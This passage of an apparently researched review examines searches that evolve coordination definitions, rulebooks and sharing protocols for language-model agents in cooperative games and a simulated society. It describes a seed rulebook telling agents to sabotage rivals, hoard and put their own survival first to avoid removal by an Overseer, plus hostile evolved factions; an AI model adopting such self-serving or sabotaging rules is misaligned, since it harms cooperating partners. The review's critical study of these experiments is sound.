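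The critic must also reason strictly from the definition, even if it seems short or incomplete, so that the score reflects the definition and not the critic's own judgment. Among the revisions that comply with the definition, it should prefer those with the highest expected reward, because otherwise it could satisfy most definitions by having Alice bail every time.

Hayler and colleagues kept the definition out of Grok's prompt to preserve variety among the programs. Variety matters because programs that already agree will score well under any definition, including a useless one. They also set Grok's temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 1 instead of the 0 they used in most other experiments. They report that adding the critic produced more diverse programs and less variable scores.

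### One run of the search

The search then goes through these steps:

1. Grok writes 15 starting programs for each game. The search stores these 30 programs and uses them for the whole run.
2. GPT-5.4 writes five *seed* definitions, each a single sentence. For each seed, the critic revises the 30 stored programs, and the simulator works out the cross-play score in both games.
3. The search draws a parent at random from the *Pareto frontier*. A definition is on the frontier unless some other definition scores at least as well in both games and better in one.
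4. GPT-5.4 edits the parent to produce a child. If the child is identical to a definition already in the pool, GPT-5.4 tries again, up to three times in total.
5. The child takes a cheap test in one game, chosen at random. Grok writes ten new programs for it, and the critic revises them once under the parent and once under the child. If the child doesn't score higher than the parent, the search drops it.
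6. A child that passes takes the full test on the 30 stored programs. If it belongs on the frontier, it joins the pool, and the search removes any definition that it now beats.
7. After 20 rounds of steps 3 to 6, the search picks a winner from the frontier by averaging each definition's scores in the two games, after putting them on a common scale.

In each test, the first-player half of every program plays with the second-player half of every other program. The smaller test uses ten programs, which give 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, so testing both the parent and the child takes 180 pairings. The full test uses fifteen programs, which give 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs per game, or 420 across both games.

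The search involved a lot of play but covered at most 25 definitions, since it started with five seeds and added no more than one child in each of 20 rounds. FunSearch, by comparison, went through about a million samples.

The quick test can also discard useful children. Suppose that under the parent definition every Cat & Dog program already removes the wall, for a score of 5. If the random draw picks Cat & Dog, a child that does equally well there and much better in Brittle Bridge will tie with its parent, and the search drops ties. The search therefore has about an even chance of discarding such a child before testing it in Brittle Bridge.

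### A selection step with invented scores

The following example, which uses invented scores, shows how the frontier works. Suppose the pool started with definitions A, B and C, and GPT-5.4 has just edited B to produce D.

| Definition | Cat & Dog | Brittle Bridge | On the frontier? | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | −60 | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 3.0 | −12 | Yes | 0.50 |
| C | 2.0 | −40 | No, B is better in both games | – |
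| D | 4.4 | −18 | Yes | 0.79 |

C could not be a parent because B beats it in both games, so the search drew from A and B and picked B. The smaller test used Cat & Dog, which was also drawn. D scored 4.1 on ten new programs against B's 2.7, so it went on to the full test. There it did worse than A in Cat & Dog and B in Brittle Bridge, but neither beats it in both games, so D joins the pool and A and B stay.

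If the search ended here, it would convert each score to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the lowest score on the frontier for that game and 1 is the highest:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

D gets (4.4 − 3.0) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 0.70 in Cat & Dog and (−18 + 60) / (−12 + 60) = 0.875 in Brittle Bridge, for a mean of about 0.79. A and B each get 1 in one game and 0 in the other, for a mean of 0.5, so D wins.

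Averaging the raw scores would have given B −4.5 and D −6.8, so B would have won. Scores in Brittle Bridge cover a much wider range, so they would dominate the average.

D would also have done badly under the rule that Agrawal and colleagues used in GEPA, which draws parents only from prompts that lead on at least one task, because D leads in neither game. That rule leaves plenty of choice when there are many tasks but little when there are only two games, so Hayler and colleagues drew parents from the whole frontier.

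A weakness of their final step is that the scale depends on which definitions are on the frontier, so a gap of 0.1 points between the best and the worst counts as much as a gap of 100. When only two definitions with different scores are left, each must lead in one game, so both get 0.50 regardless of the size of the gaps.

### Why the search reuses programs

A cross-play score depends partly on luck. Suppose a useless definition leads the critic to approve ten Cat & Dog programs exactly as Grok wrote them, and each program is equally likely to use either light code. The average over the 90 pairs is −1.1 if five programs use each code, but 2.9 if eight use one code and two use the other. A split at least that uneven happens about 11% of the time.

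If every definition got new programs, a useless child definition could therefore beat an equally useless parent by four points. The search avoids this by giving both the same starting programs. Two useless definitions then get the same split and the same score, so the child fails the low-compute test.

Storing programs for the full test also saves money. Without the store, 25 full tests would need 750 starting programs instead of 30.

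Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, used the same principle when they retested GEPA and SkillOpt, a similar system that edits a document of instructions called a skill. They tested every version of the instructions on the same questions, so that differences in question difficulty could not hide the effect of the instructions.

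They also examined a problem that shared questions don't solve. A search that tries many candidates on one small test and keeps the best will tend to keep a lucky one. If none of the candidates is really any better than the original, the winner will still seem better by roughly

(σ / √*n*) × √(2 ln *k*)

where *k* is the number of candidates, *n* is the number of test questions, and σ measures how much the difference between a candidate and the original varies from question to question. The first factor is the standard error, the usual measure of how far chance moves an average. For 25 candidates the second factor is about 2.5.

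Giummarra and colleagues describe the formula as a rough guide, but they found clear examples of the problem. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, SkillOpt raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on its selection questions from 0.620 to 0.776. But the resulting skill lowered the score on new questions by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale. GEPA's gains on mathematics carried over to new problems, where Qwen's share of correct answers rose from 82.8% to 90.4% and DeepSeek V4 Flash's rose from 85.2% to 90.8%.

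The search for a CFD faces the same risk, since every full test uses the same 30 stored programs. The smaller test reduces this risk somewhat, because a child has to beat its parent on ten programs that the search has never used. The better safeguard is to try the winning CFD on other games and models, as Hayler and colleagues did.

### Getting GPT-5.4 to propose something different

The search has too few rounds to try many near-copies of the parent. Hayler and colleagues found that varied proposals were key, and they designed the editing instructions, or *mutation operators*, to produce them.

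The search asks GPT-5.4 for one of four kinds of edit: adding a sentence, removing one, rewording or replacing one, or making a single change of whichever type it thinks best. Each kind comes in two versions. In the first, GPT-5.4 gives one answer. In the second, it gives several answers that differ as much as possible, and the search picks one at random. This makes eight operators, and the ninth has GPT-5.4 write a one-sentence definition from scratch. On average, the search uses the ninth operator in one round out of five and each of the others in one out of ten.

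Asking for several answers at once helps because chat models tend to give the same one or two safe answers when asked repeatedly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this technique, which it calls "verbalized sampling", and reports that it increases diversity in creative writing by 1.6 to 2.1 times. Asking for different answers can produce different ideas, while raising the temperature mostly changes the wording.

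GPT-5.4 gets the parent definition, an instruction for the edit, and a human-written page of background. It doesn't see the parent's score or any record of play. The background explains how cross-play works and that the critic will judge each player's half separately. It also tells GPT-5.4 to make the definition specific and unambiguous, and to prevent total failures before trying to raise scores in general.

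The paper's abstract describes automatic discovery as "removing the need for manual engineering", which is a bit strong. People no longer write the definition, but they did write the critic's instructions and a careful account of the coordination problem for GPT-5.4 to work from.

### Showing the proposer what went wrong

Hayler and colleagues also tested operators that showed GPT-5.4 the coordination failures from earlier games, either directly or in disguised form. GEPA bases its edits on such failures. In these tests, however, the operators often led to overfitting, meaning definitions too closely tied to the training games, or to poor proposals that were all much alike. The final search leaves them out. Hayler and colleagues give no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was.

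The result makes sense because a CFD has to work in games that nobody has specified yet, where a lesson about light bulbs or bridges would be of little use. With only two training games, almost any description of a failure will contain such details. Specific detail is useful when the next question will be of the same type. For example, Agrawal and colleagues show a prompt that GEPA evolved for writing search queries, which is full of lessons from particular questions. One is to look beyond a small parish to the wider region, with "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" as the sample query.

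The finding may not apply to searches with many more games, where the proposer could compare failures and identify what they have in common. Hayler and colleagues attribute the limits of the discovered definition partly to the small number of training games.

### The discovered definition

The winning definition is one 31-word sentence. An agent following it should prefer actions that would still be reasonable if its partner interpreted what they can both see in any of several plausible ways, and avoid actions that are "good only if a partner infers one specific unstated ...".

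The hand-written CFD is about 90 words long, with two questions for the agent to check and a note on how to apply them. The discovered one has no questions, no note and no mention of roles. It is short partly because the seeds were single sentences and the instructions asked for concise ones. The search could have added sentences, but a longer version never won. Hayler and colleagues don't trace how the sentence was produced, so it may have gone through several edits, or GPT-5.4 may have written it from scratch.

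The two texts also differ in what an agent has to consider. Under the hand-written CFD, it considers whether an equivalent convention could replace the one in use, while under the discovered definition it considers what would happen if the partner understood the action differently. Both lead Alice to remove the wall in Cat & Dog.

In Ad-Hoc Conventions, the ten-round version of that game, the hand-written CFD rules out an opening signal as arbitrary. The discovered definition, read carefully, allows the signal because it helps whichever way Bob first reads it, as long as he learns from a mistake. A language model may not read the definition that carefully, though. Hayler and colleagues still list excessive caution in Ad-Hoc Conventions as a weakness of CFDs in general.

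The two definitions also differ on Brittle Bridge. The hand-written CFD counts against any way of choosing a leader and gives the players no alternative. Under the discovered definition, marching straight across is a bad idea because it works only if the partner has the same leader in mind. Stepping onto the bridge and retreating if the partner steps on too is reasonable whatever the partner is thinking, and GPT-5.2's program does something like this. But the definition doesn't include a way to break ties, and two players who always retreat together will never get across.

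The definition is harder to apply to Tiny Hanabi Fixed. Nearly every model matches action A with card 1 in this game, so one could argue that only one interpretation is plausible and the players should try for the 10. But alphabetical order is also an unstated rationale, and an agent that took the second half of the sentence literally would settle for the safe 8. On that reading, the discovered definition has the same fault as the hand-written one.

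### Where the definition helped

Hayler and colleagues tested the discovered definition in four settings that differ from the one in which the search found it.

| Test | Players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text agents, self-play | Grok 4.1 Fast | Better than the hand-written CFD, which was better than none |
| Code agents, cross-model | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as well as Grok | Modest gains |
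| Code agents, same-model | The same four models | No gain across models |
| Small Hanabi, text agents | Several models | No gain from either CFD |

The first result is the most favourable. During the search, the definition served only as an instruction to a critic that revised programs. It also helped Grok when Grok chose its moves directly, without a program or critic. This suggests that researchers can search with cheap code agents and use the resulting definition for more expensive text agents.

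But the test covers only one model, playing with copies of itself, and the same model wrote the programs for the search. Self-play also favours a less restrictive definition. The hand-written CFD nearly halves Grok's self-play score in Ad-Hoc Conventions, so a new definition could beat it in that game even if it had no effect on the players.

The cross-model gains are more relevant, because CFDs exist to help agents from different developers. They are also somewhat surprising, since the search never tested a definition with programs from two different models. The gains also appeared in the ordinary set-up, where the definition goes into the prompt of the model that writes the program, which is how a developer would most likely use it. However, Hayler and colleagues call the gains modest, and they don't mention DeepSeek V3.2 when describing this test, though its programs had been among the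 least reliable in earlier tests.

Across models, the definition did not improve same-model cross-play, the measure the search was meant to improve. Hayler and colleagues excluded Grok's scores in Cat & Dog and Brittle Bridge from this test because the search had tuned the definition on them.

One likely reason for the result is that some models had no room to improve. Without any CFD, programs that Gemini 3 Pro writes independently already score a perfect 10 with each other in Cat & Dog and a perfect 100 in Ad-Hoc Conventions. They share an arbitrary code, and a definition that makes them abandon it can only lower their score. Abandoning it could help them with partners from other developers, which would explain why gains appeared in cross-model play and not here.

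### Hanabi and the missing second run

The last test used the small version of Hanabi, which has three hint tokens, one life and a maximum score of 9. Agents trained with Forkel and colleagues' high-entropy method reach 7.7, and text agents score well below that. Neither CFD raised the text agents' scores.

In one recorded game without either definition, Gemini 3 Pro gave the hint "1" to get its partner, GPT-5.2, to play a newly drawn red 1. The hint also pointed to an older yellow 1 that was no longer useful. GPT-5.2 applied the Good Touch Principle, treated both cards as playable and played the older one first. The team lost its only life and scored 0.

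The discovered definition seems to fit this mistake well. Gemini's hint was good only if GPT-5.2 worked out which of the two cards Gemini meant. The problem is probably that Hanabi has no equivalent of removing the wall, since most good hints require the partner to infer something beyond their literal content. An agent that avoided all such hints would play safely but make little progress. An agent can't work out from a general warning which inferences its partner is likely to draw.

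Hayler and colleagues do not report repeating the search. Nearly every stage is partly random, from the seeds and starting programs to the choice of parent, operator and game for the low-compute test. With at most 25 candidates, a second run could easily end with a different sentence, which might do better or worse with other models.

They also leave out a comparison with a definition written by GPT-5.4 in a single attempt from the same page of background. If that definition did as well as the winner on the same four tests, the 20 rounds of selection would have added nothing.

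## Evolved rulebooks for a simulated society

Kumar and colleagues evolved a rulebook for a small simulated society and compared it with one that a language model wrote in a single attempt. They named their method Constitutional Evolution after Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model on written principles. Kumar and colleagues instead put the rules in each agent's prompt, without training the model. Each rule has a name, a few sentences of guidance and a priority. When several rules apply, the agent follows the one with the highest priority.

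In their ICML 2026 summary, Kumar and colleagues report that the evolved rulebook scored 123% higher than generic human-written rules and 67% higher than a rulebook written by Claude Opus 4.5. These gains are large, but neither of the other rulebooks was a strong baseline.

### Six agents and an Overseer

Six text agents act on a 6×6 grid for 40 turns. Three belong to the Shelter team, which needs 150 units of wood, and three to the Market team, which needs 120 of stone and 30 of gems. Each agent sees only its own tile and the eight around it.

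On each turn an agent takes one action. It can move one tile, gather a resource, deposit it in the team's project, give it away, send a message, attack, steal or rest. An agent that sends a message therefore can't do anything else that turn. An attack has a 25% chance of eliminating its target, and a theft succeeds 40% of the time.

Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least so far. By the end, two of the six agents remain. Removal depends only on rank, so an agent can protect itself by sabotaging a rival as well as by working harder.

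### The score and its ceiling

The fitness of a rulebook is its *Stability Score*:

*S* = max(0, 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*)

*P* is productivity, the average completion of the two projects. *V* is the share of agents alive at the end. *C* is the number of attacks and thefts divided by 10, capped at 1.

The Overseer always removes four of the six agents, so *V* can't exceed 1/3. The highest possible score, with both projects complete and no conflict, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 − 0 = 0.6.

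The survival term affects the score less than its weight suggests. As long as the agents don't kill one another, *V* is always one third, which adds 0.1 to every score. Among peaceful societies, the score therefore measures only productivity. No rulebook can protect anyone from the Overseer, although Kumar and colleagues describe this term as protection for the worst-off agents.

### Three populations of rulebooks

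The search starts from a deliberately bad rulebook called Zero-Sum. Under its three rules, agents must sabotage the other team, hoard resources and put their own survival first. GPT-OSS-120B plays all six agents and also proposes new rulebooks. Its prompt for proposing them contains a rulebook, the rulebook's score, productivity and conflict rate, and a request for a better version. The prompt also includes suggestions to consider whether the rules are specific enough, whether they are in the right order and whether agents are wasting turns.

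The search tests each new rulebook in two games and selects rulebooks by their average score. It keeps three separate populations of ten rulebooks, like the islands in FunSearch. Every five iterations, it copies each population's best two rulebooks to a neighbouring population. Good rules can therefore spread, but only after the populations have had time to diverge.

MAP-Elites preserves variety within a population. It sorts rulebooks into an 8×8 grid by their number of rules and their score, and keeps only one in each cell. A new rulebook is added if its cell is empty or if it beats the one already there. A mediocre rulebook therefore competes only with others of similar length and quality, and may survive long enough for the proposer to improve it. When choosing a parent, the search takes one of the very best rulebooks 30% of the time, favours high scores 60% of the time and picks at random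 the remaining 10%.

Each population tests one new candidate rulebook in each of 30 iterations. In total, the search tests 90 rulebooks over 180 games and costs about $50 to $100.

### From sabotage to 0.577

The best run went through these stages. Social actions are messages and gifts.

| Iteration | Population | Score | Productivity | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First | 0.000 | 2% | 7% |
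| 1 | First | 0.104 | 9% | 44% |
| 4 | First | 0.147 | 9% | 29% |
| 11 | First | 0.254 | 31% | 33% |
| 18 | Second | 0.517 | 83% | 25% |
| 23 | First | 0.577 | 95% | 0.4% |

The early gains came from fewer attacks and thefts rather than higher productivity. Productivity of 9% adds about 0.045 to the score, and survival adds 0.1 once the agents stop killing one another. The total of 0.145 is almost exactly the score at iteration 4. The score at iteration 1 is about 0.04 lower, which is the penalty for two attacks or thefts per game.

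The largest jump came at iteration 18, with a rule that sends agents towards whatever their team is shortest of. At iteration 23 the first population produced a rulebook headed by "Deposit First" that scored 0.577, or 96% of the maximum. The populations had exchanged their best rulebooks at iteration 20, so the winning rulebook may build on the second population's discovery, but Kumar and colleagues don't trace which earlier rulebooks it came from.

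According to the abstract, the search had no "explicit guidance toward cooperation". Nobody told the proposer to write cooperative rules, but it had a strong hint to do so, because the score penalised conflict and the proposer saw the conflict rate.

### The seven rules

| Priority | Rule | What it tells the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deposit First | If you carry something your team needs, deposit it now. Do not move or gather. |
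| 2 | Survival Focus | Keep your deposits above those of your lowest teammate. |
| 3 | Gather & Deposit | If you carry nothing useful and stand on a needed resource, gather it. |
| 4 | Dynamic Targeting | Move towards the resource your team lacks most. If a teammate is heading for the same tile, take a free one next to it. |
| 5 | Share Resources | Give any surplus to nearby teammates. |
| 6 | Report Rich Cluster | Announce a tile only if it holds at least two needed units. |
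| 7 | Conflict Avoidance | Do not attack or steal unless someone attacked you this turn. |

The order makes the rulebook work almost like a program, so an agent rarely has to weigh one aim against another. An agent holding wood deposits it. If its hands are empty and it is standing on wood, it gathers the wood. Otherwise it walks to where wood is needed most.

Two logged turns show the effect of the Deposit First rule. In one, a Shelter agent holding a unit of wood cites the rule and deposits the wood. In the other, an agent in the same position has been told to be helpful, harmless and honest. It reasons that honesty means sharing information, so it spends its turn announcing that it has found wood and is on its way to deposit it. Agents with the generic rules took an average of 3.2 turns to deposit what they had gathered, compared with 1.1 for agents with the evolved rules. Depositing quickly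 also helps an agent survive, because the Overseer counts only deposits.

Unlike the light code in Cat & Dog, most of these rules are not conventions. For example, depositing wood at once helps the team whatever the teammates do. Rule 4 depends on what the partner does, and it has the same flaw as the rules for Brittle Bridge. If two teammates are heading for the same tile and both follow the rule, both turn aside. In this world they lose only about a turn, with no lasting harm.

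### The comparison

Kumar and colleagues ran ten games with each of four rulebooks. The "HHH" rules (helpful, harmless, honest) are their human-designed baseline.

| Rulebook | Score | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Sum | 0.000 | 26% | 0% | 100% | 10.2% |
| HHH | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 0% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 54.7% |
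| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.9% |

The evolved rulebook also gave the steadiest results, with a standard deviation of 0.008 against 0.05 for HHH.

To check that the ranking did not depend on the weights in the score, the researchers tried 27 other combinations. The evolved rules always ranked first, followed by HHH and then Zero-Sum. But no positive weights could have changed that order, because the evolved rulebook matches HHH on survival and conflict and has triple the productivity, while HHH is better than Zero-Sum on all three measures. The check would have been more informative if some rulebook had higher productivity but also more conflict than another.

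### Why less talk helped

Kumar and colleagues attribute the fall in messages to *implicit coordination*. Agents that all follow the same ordered rules can predict one another. An agent that sees a teammate carrying wood knows that the wood is about to go into the shelter, so neither needs to send a message. In one game with the evolved rules, the agents sent three messages in 40 turns, all about the same pile of stone.

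A simpler explanation is that every message used up a turn. Agents that spend 62% of their actions on messages and gifts have little time left to gather wood, whether or not their teammates can predict them. A discarded rulebook called "Altruistic Helper" failed in a similar way, because its agents kept giving resources to one another instead of depositing them.

The search history also suggests that the improvement did not come mainly from agents communicating less. Between iterations 11 and 18, productivity rose from 31% to 83%, while social actions fell only from 33% to 25%. When messages later dropped to almost none, productivity rose much less, from 83% to 95%.

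A follow-up, *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), offers a partial test. It let agents send a message and take a physical action on the same turn, in a game of 80 turns. Agents with no rulebook completed 62% of the projects on average, and agents with the same seven evolved rules completed 92%. So the rules help even when sending a message doesn't take the place of a physical action, though part of the difference comes from fighting, which the evolved rules eliminated. The follow-up doesn't include the HHH rules, and no experiment added "do not send messages" to them, which would have been the easiest way to separate the two explanations.

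Silence is not a general rule for coordination. Niranjani and colleagues also evolved rulebooks for two other games, in which agents can send a message without giving up their main move, and both rulebooks tell agents to broadcast every round.

### One population or three

Kumar and colleagues credit the separate populations with keeping the search from getting stuck. They report five runs.

| Run | Populations | Iterations | Best score |
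|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.364 |
| 2 | 1 | 30 | 0.536 |
| 3 | 1 | 30 | 0.255 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | 0.577 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | 0.530 |

In run 3, the search settled on rulebooks under which agents broadcast constantly, and it found nothing better after iteration 7. Because the run had only one population, no outside rulebook could replace them.

The explanation is plausible, but run 4 also had the advantage of testing about 90 candidates across three populations, while each single-population run tested about 30. Run 5 is a fairer comparison because it stopped early, after about 33 candidates. It did much better than runs 1 and 3 and slightly worse than run 2.

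Migration may have had little to do with that result. The search stops after ten iterations without enough improvement, so a run that ended at iteration 11 had probably come close to its final score almost immediately, before any rulebook could migrate. With only two runs compared against three, luck could also explain the difference.

The set-up matters, and people had to find settings that worked. In an early attempt, five populations exchanged half their rulebooks and became alike too soon. A temperature of 0.3 made the proposer's edits too small, while 1.5 led to edits that ruined good rulebooks. Populations of five rulebooks had too little variety, and populations of 50 were too slow.

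### How strong were the baselines?

The HHH rules were adapted from general principles for chat assistants, with a few words about gathering and depositing, rather than designed for this game. The person who wrote them apparently did not revise them after seeing how the agents played, whereas the search had feedback from 180 games. Anyone could have thought of Deposit First after reading a log in which an agent holding wood announces that it has wood.

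Kumar and colleagues blame the poor result partly on the lack of priorities among the HHH rules, but the full text in their appendix numbers the rules from 1 to 3. They also did not test a group without a rulebook, so the HHH rules may have been worse than having no rules. "Be Honest" tells agents to share accurate information about where resources are, and the agents took that as a reason to broadcast.

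Claude's rulebook is a more interesting baseline because it comes from a capable model that was given a description of the game. According to the abstract, Claude had "explicit knowledge of the objective", but the prompt printed in the appendix leaves out the score formula. The prompt describes the grid, the teams, the actions and the Overseer, and even includes the statements that there is "no explicit winner" and that the projects may or may not be finished. Claude therefore had no information that completing the projects accounts for half the score, or that a fight lowers it.

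The missing formula is only part of the explanation. The prompt included the limit of one action per turn, but Claude still wrote a rule telling agents to share information through broadcasts and private messages. Its first rule, to put gathering and depositing "above all else", resembled Deposit First. But Claude did not specify what an agent should do on a turn when it could either deposit or talk, and more than half of the agents' actions were social.

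Claude also got one attempt, limited to six rules, and all ten games tested that same rulebook. A second attempt might have done better or worse. The evolved rulebook was the best of about 90, and its proposer saw the score after each test. The comparison shows that many attempts with feedback beat one attempt without it. Testing whether populations and migration add anything would require letting Claude read the scores and revise its rules a few times.

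The evolved rulebook's ten final games include the two search games that helped get it selected, but this overlap matters little. Those two games averaged 0.577, so the other eight must have averaged about 0.551, still far above Claude's 0.332.

### Numbers that do not add up

The published description of the game is hard to reconcile with the results. Six agents play the first ten turns, five the next ten, then four, then three, for 180 actions in all. At one unit per gather, agents that only gathered would collect 180 of the 300 units the projects need, yet the evolved rulebook reached 91% productivity. The appendix also lists 15.3 gathers and 18.3 deposits per agent, as if some units were deposited twice. The highest of the ten final scores is listed as 0.570, although two of those games averaged 0.577.

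The simulator probably gave out resources more generously than the description suggests. All four rulebooks presumably ran in the same simulator, so their ranking should stand, but the explanations are less certain. If an agent can carry any amount, as the appendix states, and deposit it all at once, gathering several units first would save turns, and Deposit First would be poor advice. Claude's prompt stated that an agent can carry only one item, so Claude may have been writing rules for a slightly different game.

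### Other maps and other games

All six agents in the February experiments ran on one model, shared one rulebook and played one game. The settings also list a single random seed for the grid, so every test may have used the same map.

The follow-up resolves the concern about the map, since the seven rules scored between 0.438 and 0.500 on ten different maps. The maximum score in that test is only 0.5, because the Overseer removes everyone in 80 turns. Niranjani and colleagues also added a group without a rulebook, which the earlier study lacked, and a group whose agents proposed rules and voted on them every ten turns.

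| Game | No rulebook | Rules by vote | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 turns | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods, multiplier 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, multiplier 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The voters on the grid wrote rules about mentorship, penalties and bonuses of up to 20%, none of which the simulator could carry out. This supports the February paper's argument for giving agents specific instructions they can act on directly. In the trading game, where a good offer depends on the other agent's hidden needs, the differences were too small to mean much.

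In the public goods game, each of six players gets 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool and divides it equally. The evolved rules tell everyone to contribute all 10 tokens. With a multiplier of 1.5, the pool grows from 60 to 90 and everyone gets 15. When the researchers lowered the multiplier to 0.75 and kept the rules, the pool shrank to 45 and everyone got 7.5, less than the 10 they could have kept. The evolved rulebook had performed best at the original multiplier but performed worst at the lower one, because it told players to contribute everything without explaining why.

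It also told players to spend a token punishing anyone who contributed less than 10. No voting group ever proposed such a rule, and Niranjani and colleagues think this explains much of the difference. That explanation is doubtful because the conflict score they report for this game, which counts the tokens spent on punishment, was zero in every run. The players seem to have contributed because the first rule told them to.

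### A hostile faction

Three agents with the February rulebook also faced three opponents whose rules evolved against them. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) used an 8×8 grid with no Overseer and hid which side each agent belonged to. The search rewarded the hostile side for its lead over the rulebook's followers. The hostile side never took the lead in 30 generations, and it trailed by 0.27 on average.

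That is encouraging, but the search was not a strong attacker. When the researchers rewarded it only for lowering the followers' score, the score fell to 0.129 by generation 5 but rose to 0.492 by the end. That run tested each candidate in two games, as the February search had. With five games per candidate, the final score was about 0.175.

The researchers also wrote a hostile 20-line program by hand that walks to the nearest opponent and attacks. It could apparently tell allies from opponents, which the language-model agents could not. It eliminated every follower of the evolved rulebook by turn 8.

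## Evolved programs that decide who shares what with whom

Kumar and colleagues' rulebook works only if the agents read and follow it. Colas and colleagues searched for a coordination rule that the agents never see, called a *transmission protocol*. This program determines which pieces of information each member of a group receives from the others, and when. The members choose what to do with the information.

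### The discovery game

The group plays a version of the video game Little Alchemy 2. A player starts with air, water, earth and fire and makes new elements by combining two at a time. Fire and water make steam, for example. New elements stay in the player's inventory. There are 720 elements in all.

Only 3,452 of 259,560 combinations, or about one in 75, make anything, according to Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*. They analysed the games of 29,493 people, who on average tried 158 combinations and ended up with 51 elements.

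In Colas and colleagues' version, ten simulated agents each try one combination per step for 150 steps. The group's score is the number of different elements its members find, so an element that all ten find counts once.

The agents imitate a habit that Brändle and colleagues found in human players, who prefer elements that open up further possibilities. The *empowerment* of an element is the number of different elements it can help to make. It is 83 for "human" but only 1 for "alien", which leads to nothing except "UFO". An agent values a combination at

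P(success) × Σ P(*r*) Emp(*r*)

where the sum runs over the possible results *r*, P(*r*) is the probability of each result if the combination works, and Emp(*r*) is its empowerment, or 0 if the agent already owns it. The probabilities come from neural networks that guess what two named things would make, as a stand-in for common sense.

Suppose an agent gives clay and life a 40% chance of making a human and expects no other result. Trying the combination is worth 0.4 × 83, or about 33. If the agent learns that someone else's attempt worked, the value rises to 83. If it learns that the attempt failed, the value falls to 0, and the agent saves a step by not trying it.

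### Twenty memories per step

A *memory* records which two elements an agent combined in one attempt and what they made, if anything. At the start of each step, the protocol picks memories and sends them to other agents. A recipient can also borrow the elements named in a memory for that step only. An agent that has never owned clay can therefore try combining it once with one of its own elements, and the agent keeps any new element that results.

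Each agent can take in at most 20 memories per step. If a protocol sends more, the simulator keeps a random 20. By step 100, the nine other agents have made 900 attempts in total, so a protocol that sends everything delivers a random 2% of them, most of them old. A protocol that chooses the 20 well can do much better.

The choice matters even more because an agent that has received something has a 50% chance of considering only combinations with at least one received element. On those steps, the protocol largely determines what the agent can try.

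Even with this limit, a protocol can share every new memory as it is produced, because the nine other agents together produce only nine per step.

### A protocol as a program

Each protocol is a short Python program. At every step it reads each agent's inventory and list of past attempts and returns a list of memories for each recipient. It can't put an element in an inventory, choose an agent's next combination or look up how an agent values a combination.

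The best program from the first of the five searches goes through these steps:

1. It counts how many agents own each element.
2. It lists the successful recipes whose result fewer than a quarter of the agents own, with the rarest first. In a group of ten, that means one or two owners.
3. For each recipient, it goes through the list and skips any element that the recipient owns or that the program has already sent it. It stops after 12 recipes.
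4. It fills the remaining places with other agents' failures, but only those that the recipient could repeat because it owns both ingredients.

If only agent 7 has made clay, the program sends the recipe to the other nine agents, and any of them can borrow clay for a step. If agent 7 has also tried combining air with clay and got nothing, the program sends that result only to agents that own both.

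### Baselines from research on groups

Earlier research mostly studied fixed or changing *networks*, which determine who hears from whom regardless of what anyone knows. The best-known result comes from an experiment in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016). Groups of six people mixed ingredients to produce a virtual remedy. Good mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, and after the third ingredient on either path, further progress required combining the two.

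In the fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each trial. The partly connected groups were split into three pairs, with occasional visits between pairs. None of the fully connected groups found the third ingredient on both lines, while 58% of the partly connected groups did. The fully connected groups were ahead early, but their members copied whichever line did well first and neglected the other.

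People also converge like this on simpler tasks. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had people guess numbers and see their neighbours' scores. They found that groups tended to settle on similar solutions even when another was equally good.

But more contact sometimes works better. Derex and Boyd discuss an earlier experiment in which well-connected groups did better at finding the best spot on a map. A person could jump to any point in one move, so a group that had converged on a poor spot could still leave it.

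Nisioti, Risi and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models*, tested sharing networks in Little Alchemy 2 with six copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Models split into pairs, with visits between pairs, did better than models that were all connected to each other, but only when the simulator added each discovery directly to the neighbours' inventories. When the models had to copy discoveries themselves, they did so slowly and incompletely, and the network structure made no difference.

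Colas and colleagues turned this research into five baselines.

| Baseline | Who receives what |
|---|---|
| Asocial | Nobody receives anything. |
| Stochastic | Every agent receives 20 random memories from random others at each step. |
| Paired | Each agent has a fixed partner and receives up to 10 of its memories about half the time. |
| Dynamic | As in Paired, but one agent is always visiting another pair, for 20 steps at a time. |
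| Random graph | Any two agents have a 20% chance of being neighbours. About half the time, an agent receives up to 10 memories from one neighbour. |

They later added others, including rings and tightly knit cliques like those compared in *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution*. Another addition was a schedule that alternates three steps of solitary work with one step of general sharing. None of these performed nearly as well as the evolved protocols.

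All of these baselines pick memories at random from the sender's whole past, so at step 100 only a tenth of the memories they send come from the last ten steps. This makes them weaker than the experiments they are based on. The people in Derex and Boyd's groups saw one another's latest remedies.

The five baselines found 66 to 70 elements after 150 steps, and the group that shared nothing found about 67. The best sharing method among the baselines therefore added only about three elements.

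### The search

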